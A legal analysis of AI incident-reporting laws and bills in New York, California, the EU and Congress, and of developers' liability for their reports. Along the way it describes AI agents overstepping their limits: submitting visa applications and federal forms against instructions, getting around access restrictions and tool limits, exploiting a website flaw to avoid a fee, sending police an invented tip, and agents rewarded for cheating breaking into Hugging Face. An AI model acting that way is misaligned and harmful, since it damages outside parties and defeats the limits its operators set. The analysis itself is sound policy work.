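Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul had wanted to adopt California's 15-day deadline and to require reports only for confirmed incidents. Legislators negotiated a stricter rule, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. Developers will have 72 hours to report, and they must do so if they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the 72-hour deadline survived the final amendments, which brought several of the act's definitions closer to California's.

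| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
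| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Reporting privilege, immunity for sharing, non-waiver clause | None | None |

A developer that reports within 72 hours based on a reasonable belief will often get something wrong, and the act gives it no special protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes. Before the final amendments, Berman and Oberfield wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that companies could limit their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled. Drawing that distinction can make a report less damaging as evidence, but it cannot keep the report from a jury, and it gives the developer a reason to blame its suppliers.

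New York's common law gives a developer less protection than California's does when its incident report blames a supplier. In *Stega v. New York Downtown Hospital* (2018), the state's highest court gave only a qualified privilege to statements that hospital officials had made to an FDA investigator about a former colleague, partly because she could not contest the accusation in the FDA's process. A supplier wrongly blamed in a New York incident report would probably be in the same position, and could sue a developer that acted with malice.

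The office that receives reports may forward them to other public bodies. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, it must consider sending them to the state attorney general "as appropriate", so the official who enforces the law may read a developer's account. A forwarded report stays exempt from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Other developers may learn from it that a certain kind of failure is common, but probably not how to prevent it.

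Illinois's SB 315 also covers incident reporting. Each additional state that requires reports adds a recipient and possibly a deadline, and one state's promise of confidentiality does not bind the others. Even if a state created a full reporting privilege, federal courts could still order the developer to produce the report in cases involving federal claims, because federal privilege law applies to those claims.

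California also considered protecting developers from the underlying claims. Early drafts of SB 813 offered a developer a defence in injury lawsuits if a private body had certified that it met safety standards, whether or not it disclosed incidents and near misses. The bill changed considerably before the state enacted it in September 2026, so those drafts are a poor guide to what a developer can now argue.

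### Twenty visa applications

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on several incidents in which its models took unintended actions on outside websites. The company began reviewing transcripts in July, after concerns about its cybersecurity tests, and later widened the search to less serious cases. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* lists Anthropic's categories: exploiting flaws in other companies' software, submitting sensitive forms without permission, getting around access restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on Anthropic's own web tools.

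The State Department was one of the agencies affected. A testing model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them. It said the model had not hacked its systems.

Anthropic described a case in which a model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, could not use it, and instead found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, so it is unclear whether this is how the visa applications came about. Another account of the report, TGCOM24's *Anthropic*, citing the Washington Post, describes one agent that submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, and another that exploited a design flaw in a state website to get public data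 without paying the usual fee.

The visa applications are a good test of the 2015 Act because the model caused the problem without being told to and without breaking into anything. The Act's protection depends on a "cybersecurity threat", which it defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition doesn't require that a human make the effort or that the operator intend it, although Congress had human hackers in mind in 2015.

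The act should therefore cover much of what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in, including the software flaw and the method the agents used to exploit it. It less clearly covers why the agents behaved this way. A company could argue that training that rewards cheating is an "attribute" of the threat, which the definition also includes. A judge might reply that people can recognise or stop the intrusion without knowing how the intruder was trained.

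The visa applications fit the definition poorly. The form was open to the public, and the model did not defeat any security control by filling it in. Anthropic's best argument would be that false applications damaged the integrity of the department's records, but that reading would make nearly any false statement on a website a cyber threat. The 2015 Act would probably not protect a warning from Anthropic to other developers that a model may look for the real form when a practice one fails.

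That may not matter much for this warning, which accuses nobody, but it would matter more if the warning named a contractor that had set up the test badly. Some of Anthropic's earlier test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder. A report that blames such a partner runs a real risk of a defamation claim, but the misunderstanding is also one of the details another developer would most want to know.

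### What counts as a control incident

A week after Anthropic's report, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance with a definition that fits these events better. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance recommends ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if those limits are only implicit. A control near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

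In a control incident, the AI is the source of the problem. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a control incident need not involve an attack on a computer system. Examples in the guidance include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The two categories overlap when an agent breaks into another company's systems.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If an outsider hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident, but the 2015 Act covers such an attack well. The table applies the guidance, the 2015 Act and SB 53 to five cases. Apart from the state officials' view of the Hugging Face break-in, its classifications are judgements based on the definitions, and no court has ruled on them.

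| Event | Control incident? | Does the 2015 Act cover a technical warning? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, for the flaws and methods | No, according to state officials |
| A model submits 20 incomplete visa applications | Yes if the actions were "significant", otherwise perhaps a near miss | Probably not | No |
| A model sends Philadelphia police an invented tip | Arguable | Probably not | No |
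| An agent exploits a flaw to avoid a fee on a state website | Probably | Yes | No |
| An agent obeys an outsider's hidden instructions and steals data | No | Yes | Only if the harm is severe |

The Philadelphia case could be argued either way because the model had been given online tasks and, as Khaama Press notes, Anthropic had not explicitly told it to avoid submitting forms. An implicit limit may be enough under the guidance, and few operators would expect a model to invent evidence about a homicide. But a company could honestly conclude that the model was doing roughly what it was asked to do.

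A developer may not know on the first day which category applies. If an agent has stolen data, for example, the developer may be able to tell only from the logs whether an outsider planted an instruction. It would have to decide where to report, and what protection to expect, before it knew.

### Reporting to NIST and the NSA

Under the guidance, developers should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialised centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. The state laws do not require this kind of candid explanation.

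The voluntary channel offers no legal protection of its own. The National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, noting that the guidance does not mention privilege.

If Congress extends the 2015 Act beyond December 11, a developer could try to rely on it when reporting to NIST or the NSA. The act's public-records exemption and non-waiver rule would then cover any cyber threat indicators in the report. But an email to NIST would bypass the Department of Homeland Security's system, so the developer might face a legal claim for sharing information that it could have sent through CISA without that risk.

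The act also generally bars regulators from using the indicators they receive to regulate a company's "lawful activities". This helps a company that was the victim of a break-in more than one whose agents carried it out, since entering someone else's computers without permission is often unlawful.

The confidentiality of reports outside the 2015 Act, such as one about the visa applications, would depend mainly on the ordinary exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act. NIST could strengthen a developer's position by promising in writing to keep reports private, because the Supreme Court left open in *Argus Leader* whether such a promise is necessary. Another statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, so a report sent there may be safer from public requests.

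NIST and the NSA, which receive the reports, do not regulate AI companies, just as NASA does not regulate pilots. But pilots have an assurance that their reports will not reach an enforcement agency and count against them, and the guidance gives AI developers no such assurance.

Following the guidance could even increase a developer's legal risk. It recommends sharing timelines and transcripts with the security teams of affected companies, which may later sue. If those documents were work product, giving them to a likely opponent would probably forfeit the protection. The guidance also recommends a report after every incident. A judge could cite this as evidence that a sensible developer would have written one whether or not it expected a lawsuit, which is the reasoning the court used to reject Capital One's work-product claim.

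The National Law Review predicts that the ten practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A plaintiff could then quote a developer's report to show that the developer had not followed the practices. Following them would also help a developer defend itself, which may be the best legal reason to keep good records.

The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did, and for preserving model weights and test environments when they are needed for an investigation. If developers comply, injured parties will have more evidence when a report is privileged.

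### Is reporting voluntary?

The White House's position on the day Anthropic published its report was much firmer than the guidance that came a week later. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just established, said companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. PJ Media points out that the task force specified no penalty for companies that failed to comply.

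The task force also did not identify a statute that imposes this duty. Without one, it would be hard to punish a company merely for staying silent, although an agency could still act on the incident itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* shows that a week later the agencies drew the usual distinction between legally required reporting and voluntary sharing.

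Anthropic's experience suggests why a company might hesitate to use a voluntary channel. It told the White House about cases that, in its view, "had minimal real-world impact". The task force responded with a public statement about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which would be hard to prove if the company did not know what its model had done. But the word "fraudulent" might still discourage a developer from disclosing a similar case.

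Long delays help explain the government's impatience. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police and another nine to report it. In the TechRadar article, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The guidance tells developers to notify the organisations their agents affect, but gives those organisations little advice on what to do next, so his complaint that it addresses developers and leaves out those organisations is only partly fair.

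### The recommendation of November 12

The task force met on November 12 and recommended that agencies temporarily be more lenient. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that it had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. News reports disagree about who would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, based on a Bloomberg story, describes the policy as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents.

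Other reports describe legal relief for the victims of attacks. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quotes its reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". In CNA, a spokesperson likewise links freedom from legal consequences to operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treats national standards for AI developers' incident reports as a separate agenda item.

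The second reading is more likely. Geller quotes the task force's own words, which fit a bank hacked by an AI agent much better than the company that built the agent. CNA's account also comes from an official statement, while the Bloomberg version reached Shorouk News through an anonymous official and at least one other outlet. The two subjects came up at the same meeting, so a reporter could easily have merged them.

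If this is right, the relief would have helped Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI. A frontier developer would qualify only when somebody attacked it, for instance to steal its model weights. Victims have information worth sharing. Hugging Face, for example, found the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But victims usually cannot explain why an agent attacked them.

The task force only recommended that agencies refrain from enforcement. Each agency would have to adopt the recommendation, and none appears to have done so by early December. Even if they all did, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Shorouk News reports that the Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force, and that the commission had begun preparing possible legal action against AI companies weeks earlier. A developer would want a written policy from the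 commission before relying on the recommendation.

On November 9, CISA made a smaller change by introducing a more detailed form for voluntary cyber incident reports, but the form adds no legal protection. According to MeriTalk, it includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. These questions suit a company describing an intruder. A developer could use them to explain how its agent got into another company's network, but they don't cover the agent's training or instructions.

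### What developers can promise one another

Developers can create some protection by contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. NIST's slides from a May 2026 federal workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish such continuing exchange from incident reporting, which they define as formal notice to a government body.

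A sharing contract can require recipients to keep a report confidential and use it only for safety. If a competitor leaked the report or used it in advertising, the developer could sue for breach. Confidentiality terms also help preserve trade secrets. They support an argument that the report keeps its work-product protection, because the developer has not made it more likely to reach an opponent in litigation.

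Members could also promise not to sue one another over honest mistakes in shared reports. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud or wilful injury, so a member that deliberately lied about a rival would still be liable.

The contract binds only those who sign it. JFrog could still sue over a false statement about its software unless it joined the arrangement, and an injured person could subpoena the report from any member that had received it. A confidentiality clause does not override a court order, but it can require the recipient to warn the developer before complying, which gives the developer time to ask a judge to restrict who sees the report.

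Competitors cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange cyber threat information, but an unexpected capability may have nothing to do with a cyber threat. Sharing information about such a capability for safety reasons is not automatically illegal, but the antitrust risk grows if the companies also reveal release dates or agree to delay a product. A cautious lawyer may therefore limit the conversation to software flaws.

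### Reporting in the European Union

The European Union requires reports of a wider range of incidents than California does. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A single case can count as a serious incident if it involves a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

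Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories have two days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. They then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule allows for an incomplete first report, so a later correction looks less like an admission that the company understated the problem.

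Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information and trade secrets they receive, but it does not make the developer's own copy of a report privileged in court. The Commission receives the reports and enforces the rules, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A candid report could therefore lead to a penalty, although failing to report could too.

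The EU's AI Act contains no protections comparable to those the EU gives people who report aviation incidents. Regulation 376/2014 generally forbids authorities from using aviation incident reports to attribute blame or liability. It also bars member states from bringing proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report, with exceptions that include serious negligence and cases under national criminal law.

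The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give injured consumers better access to developers' evidence. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who presents enough facts to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting access to a document or a hearing. This will be a considerable change for some plaintiffs, because many European countries have never had discovery on the American scale.

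Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI, because only individuals can claim under it and the agents were part of an internal test rather than a product on the market. The resulting report could still matter in a later case. Suppose a developer finds that its training rewards cheating, sells a model trained the same way, and the model deletes a customer's family photographs. The customer could ask for the earlier report as evidence that the product was defective. If the developer disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume the product was defective unless the developer proved otherwise.

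## What would the bills before Congress change?

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require frontier developers to report incidents to the Department of Commerce. The AI Incident Reporting Act would keep a developer's report out of lawsuits and enforcement cases against that developer. The FRONTIER Act would displace state reporting laws, but it contains no reporting privilege. Neither bill expressly bars legal claims over the sharing of incident reports, and both would still allow people harmed by an incident to sue.

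### What Moran's bill would require

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters, he described it as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers.

A developer would have to report any event on the bill's list within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had happened. The list includes a model trying to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to a system. It also includes credible attempts to steal a model's weights and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities. Many near misses would count, because an attempt is reportable even if it fails. Under a separate clause, developers would also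 have to report serious near misses that their own safeguards did nothing to prevent.

Moran's bill requires more explanation than California does. The developer must report the causes of the incident as far as it knows them, including any safeguard that failed, and must send further reports as it learns more.

If this had been law in July, and Commerce had already designated OpenAI's models, the July 5 alert would probably have triggered a report. Agents had taken over an internal server, which looks like unauthorised access, so the report would have been due on July 12, during the break-in. If the June 27 alert also counted, the deadline would have been July 4, a week before the break-in began. OpenAI might have relied on the bill's exclusion for behaviour that a test is designed to produce, but ExploitGym was not meant to make agents attack OpenAI's own server. The exclusion also applies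 only if the test alone produced the behaviour and the model would not do something similar in ordinary use.

### Secrecy and waiver

The bill's legal protections are in Section 2(d), which directs Commerce to set up procedures for protecting sensitive information and exempts the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws.

The federal exemption is stronger than the one for confidential commercial information because it uses Exemption 3, which lets an agency withhold whatever another statute specifically protects. Commerce would not have to determine whether a report was commercial or whether the developer normally kept such information private. The exemption would protect an embarrassing account of who ignored an alert as fully as it would protect a trade secret.

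Congress would still hear about some reports, because Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Section 2(d) would not stop those members from writing public letters like those OpenAI received in August and September.

Submitting a report would not waive attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade-secret protection. For these reports, Congress would adopt the selective waiver that the Ninth Circuit refused to create in *Pacific Pictures*. A developer in California could give Commerce its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it from a plaintiff. The clause protects only what the developer submits to Commerce, so sending the same analysis to a competitor could still waive the privilege.

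### In court

Under the reporting privilege in section 2(d)(4)(A) of Moran's bill, nobody could obtain the report in discovery, introduce it as evidence or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". The privilege would also cover drafts and messages, but only if the developer created them for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting the report, so an engineer's chat messages from the night of the incident would remain available. CIRCIA has the same sole-purpose limit.

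The privilege would work well against a lawsuit like LASST's, because the complaint could not quote the filed report. But section 2(d)(4)(C) preserves liability for the incident if the plaintiff can establish it with information "obtained independently of the report".

That phrase could cause disputes. Suppose a report leaks, and a plaintiff learns from it that an alert arrived on June 27 and demands that alert. The developer would say that she found this evidence through the report. She would answer that any competent lawyer would have demanded every alert from that summer. A judge would probably accept her answer if she had asked for all the alerts from the start, but a request for only the June 27 alert would look suspicious.

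CIRCIA keeps a report out of every case, no matter who the defendant is, but Moran's privilege protects only the developer that filed the report. The report could still be used against at least two other kinds of defendant.

If OpenAI reported that a flaw in software supplied by JFrog was to blame for an incident, someone suing only JFrog could ask OpenAI for the report. Even if the hearsay rule kept the report from the jury, the plaintiff would have read OpenAI's account before deciding whether to sue OpenAI as well. She could not use the report in a suit against OpenAI, but she would know what other evidence to look for.

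Employees are also exposed, because the company submits the report. If an engineer dismissed an alert, a prosecutor or plaintiff could argue that the privilege does not cover a case against the engineer personally. Such cases would be rare, since companies have more money and are usually liable for their employees' mistakes. But a careful lawyer would still have to warn the engineers who know most about an incident, and the privilege is supposed to encourage those engineers to speak candidly. Congress could fix both problems by using CIRCIA's wording.

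### What regulators could do with a report

Moran's bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. This protection is stronger than the leniency the White House task force recommended in November, because a statute would bind every agency and state attorney general. It also protects developers more than CIRCIA does, which lets federal prosecutors use a report to pursue crimes arising from the incident. If a developer's agents had broken into another company, the bill would let Commerce send the report to the FBI, but prosecutors could not introduce it as evidence against the developer.

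A saving provision weakens the bar by letting federal agencies use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose Commerce learns from a report that a model is still attacking hospitals, and another law lets it order the developer to shut the model down. The developer could argue that the order is regulation and therefore barred. Commerce could answer that the order prevents a risk to public safety, and it would have the better argument because the saving provision overrides the bar. A fine for past carelessness is harder to justify as prevention, although an agency could argue that it deters future incidents.

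State officials could not rely on this provision because it covers the Secretary and "any other agency", and the bill defines "agency" using a federal statute that includes only federal bodies.

### If the report contains a lie

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no exception for knowingly false reports. But it still allows a report to be used to enforce "the requirements of this section", one of which is to describe the incident. Commerce could therefore use a false report to impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

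It is less clear whether prosecutors could use the report to charge the developer under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the general law against false statements to the government. They would have to show the court what the developer wrote, but the bill keeps the report out of any criminal case against that developer. Prosecutors could argue that punishing a lie in a required report enforces the reporting requirement, that courts interpret privileges narrowly, and that Congress is unlikely to have wanted to protect liars.

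The developer would answer that section 1001 is a different law, and that the bill's enforcement provisions mention only civil penalties and civil lawsuits. Congress has also been clearer elsewhere. The federal immunity statute expressly allows witnesses who are ordered to testify under immunity to be prosecuted later for lying. On the text alone, the developer probably has the slightly better argument. Prosecutors could more easily charge the employee who wrote the lie, because the privilege protects only the company. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that preserves prosecutions for false statements.

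A private victim of a lie would be in a worse position. Suppose OpenAI had told Commerce that JFrog ignored repeated warnings, knowing that this was untrue. The bill does not bar JFrog from suing for defamation, but JFrog could not obtain the report or show it to the court, so it would have no way to prove what OpenAI had said. The saving provisions do not help, because they preserve liability for the incident rather than for the report. In practice, the privilege would block most sharing claims over the filed report, including claims over deliberate lies. That is close to the complete immunity the Second Circuit gave banks in *Lee*, although nothing in the bill suggests that Moran intended it.

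Moran's bill would protect a confidential report to the government, but not a warning that the developer sends to other companies or posts online. If the developer emailed the same false sentence to five competitors, JFrog could sue over it and use the email as evidence. Yet other companies are the ones that could fix the weakness soonest. If the developer told only the government, they would learn only what Commerce chose to pass on.

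The part of the bill headed "Good-faith reporting" directs Commerce to design the rules so that companies can report before they know all the facts. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran describes this as allowing companies to file an initial disclosure and follow up later. This schedule is sensible and should make corrections look routine, but the provision creates no legal defence, so someone could still sue a company over an honest mistake.

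### The copy in Sacramento

Moran's bill contains no preemption clause, so a developer would still have to report the most serious incidents to California and New York. Those states' laws do not keep the reports out of court, so a plaintiff who could not get the federal report would ask for the state one.

If a developer sent the same text to Commerce and California, its lawyers could argue that the federal privilege covers the text wherever it appears. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Guillen*, where a document's protection depended on who held it and why. A judge who followed that approach would protect the copy made for Commerce and order the developer to produce the one made for California. The drafts would lose protection too, because the developer would not have written them solely for the federal report.

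Developers could respond by sending California only the facts it requires and giving their explanation of the incident only to Commerce. That might work for now, because California requires so little. But any state could reduce the value of the federal privilege by requiring more, as Florida did with hospitals.

The same reasoning applies to a report that the developer publishes. The privilege would probably not have covered the document OpenAI put on its website in August, even if OpenAI had filed the same findings with Commerce. The bill could therefore discourage public reports, because a company's lawyers would point out that only the confidential version was protected.

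### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed organisations to assess how they manage catastrophic risks.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that a "critical safety incident" had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The definition resembles California's, but it counts any "loss of control", while California counts the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The bill does not define the phrase, but agents that escape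 a test environment and attack another company would seem to fit.

The report could be short. It would have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

Developers would submit these reports "confidentially", and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who need them. However, the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only the assessors' reports and related material. To withhold incident reports, Commerce would have to rely on the exemption for confidential commercial information, which might not cover an account of human error.

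California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. If the FRONTIER Act replaced those states' reporting schemes, developers would have an uncertain exemption instead of a clear one. The sponsors may have overlooked this, because adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

State attorneys general could also choose to receive every incident report. The bill does not limit how they use the reports, and it does not override state public-records laws. An attorney general could use a candid account of a missed alert in a consumer-protection case. This is probably the strongest reason in the bill for a developer's lawyer to keep reports short. State access also has a benefit, since federal officials might be slow to act against a favoured company.

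The penalties encourage prompt reports more than frank ones. The limit is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A report filed ten days late could therefore bring a penalty of up to $10 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. IAPP's *A view from DC* made the same comparison about an earlier draft of the bill, noting that state laws cap the total penalty for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million.

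The FRONTIER Act contains no reporting privilege, immunity for sharing or non-waiver clause for developers. It penalises false statements in several documents, including the transparency reports that developers publish about new models, but not in incident reports. However, nothing in the bill would prevent a prosecution under section 1001 for false statements in an incident report.

The bill gives outside assessors generous immunity. If a model they have assessed causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue them for the resulting losses unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and normally gets no discovery until a judge has ruled on any motion to dismiss. Because this immunity blocks claims over the underlying harm, it goes further than any protection either bill gives developers. The sponsors presumably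 feared that nobody would take the job without it. A developer that files a report gets no similar immunity, even if it makes an honest mistake about a supplier.

### Would ordinary negligence claims survive?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or reporting incidents to governments. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

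California might argue that its reporting duty, in force since January 2026, is not "new" and so falls outside the clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause, but a court would give more weight to the statute than to its sponsors' summary. If Congress wants to displace those laws, naming them in the bill would be safer.

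Most negligence claims should survive. Section 9 covers only disclosure, audits and reporting, and a claim that a developer failed to secure its test environment concerns none of these. That is true even if the word "requirement" includes negligence duties, as it did in *Riegel*. A saving clause also protects "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. LASST's claims under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws should survive for the same reasons.

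Claims over a failure to warn are less certain. Suppose a developer knows that its agents tend to attack outside systems when a task is impossible, but tells nobody, and one of the agents shuts down a power grid. The victims argue that the developer should have warned its customers. The developer replies that requiring a warning would force it to disclose information about a catastrophic risk, which is one of the three areas reserved for federal law. The victims should usually win, because the duty to warn applies to ladder manufacturers as well as AI companies. Still, *Geier* shows that a saving clause does not always protect a state claim.

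The sponsors' June draft, described below, was clearer because it stated that its preemption section did not abridge or alter any remedy under a state's common law. The FRONTIER Act omits this statement. Courts give little weight to changes between a draft and a bill, but a defence lawyer would certainly mention the omission.

Defamation law is also generally applicable, so a supplier could sue over a false report. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws that require developers to report, but others could still sue developers under state law over what they report.

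### The June draft and the 2015 cybersecurity law

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, on June 4. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill. The draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, defined to include any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The FRONTIER Act omits the draft's protection against retaliation for employees who report violations of federal AI law.

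The draft would have given a federal AI centre a basis in statute. Information that developers gave the centre to help with its general duties would have been exempt from public-records requests, and no government could have used that information to regulate the activity it described. These protections seem to cover voluntary sharing but not required incident reports, which appear in a different part of the draft. A developer could therefore have had more protection for a near miss it reported voluntarily than for a serious incident it had to report. If the sponsors intended this difference, it may be a reasonable way to encourage voluntary reports.

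Neither kind of report would have been privileged in court. The section creating the centre would also have expired after three years, and it did not specify whether earlier reports would then stay secret, so a developer would have had good reason to worry about how much to write in the third year.

The most useful protection for sharing between companies was in another part of the draft. Roll Call reports that the draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the extension included liability protections. The extension would have kept the existing bar on lawsuits over technical cyber warnings and ended the series of short renewals. It would not obviously have helped with incidents such as Anthropic's visa applications, which are hard to describe as cyber threats. The FRONTIER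 Act omits the extension, which now depends on the defence and funding bills.

The draft's preemption clause attracted more criticism than its reporting rules. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Together with the sentence about common-law remedies, this wording left negligence claims safer than the FRONTIER Act does, but it would have displaced a wider range of state AI legislation. Legis1 called preemption the "sharpest fault line" and noted, citing Roll Call, that the clause had caused significant pushback even for Trahan. The House Democratic Commission on AI said that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". By contrast, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

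### Other proposals, and what could pass

House Democrats drafted a bill in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and Anthropic has proposed a bill of its own. Easier lawsuits would raise or lower the risk a developer takes by reporting, depending on what becomes easier. If plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness, a report showing that staff ignored an alert would matter less, because the developer would be liable anyway. If they still had to prove carelessness but could recover more money, the same report would put the developer at greater risk. A reporting privilege would also be harder to justify in a law meant to help injured people, unless that law gave them another way to get the facts.

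The annual defence bill is another possible route. In May, a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Department of Defense. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) notes that the proposal included protected disclosures but left other details vague. The programme was designed for the military's own use of AI, so it would set a precedent for frontier developers but would not protect them.

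None of these proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor of his bill, H.R. 9477, which by July 20 had only been referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. By September 9, it had only been referred to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

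The Democratic majorities in the new Congress will probably help the FRONTIER Act more than Moran's bill, because the Act already has Democratic sponsors. Some Democrats may still vote against it because of its approach to state laws. Congress could combine the two bills. The FRONTIER Act needs a rule on how courts may use its incident reports, and Moran's privilege would be more useful if developers did not have to file an unprotected copy with a state.

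The table compares the two bills and the June draft by the protection each would give a developer that reports an incident.

| Protection | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality from public-records requests | Yes, under federal, state and local law | No specific exemption for incident reports | For information volunteered to the federal AI centre, but probably not for required incident reports |
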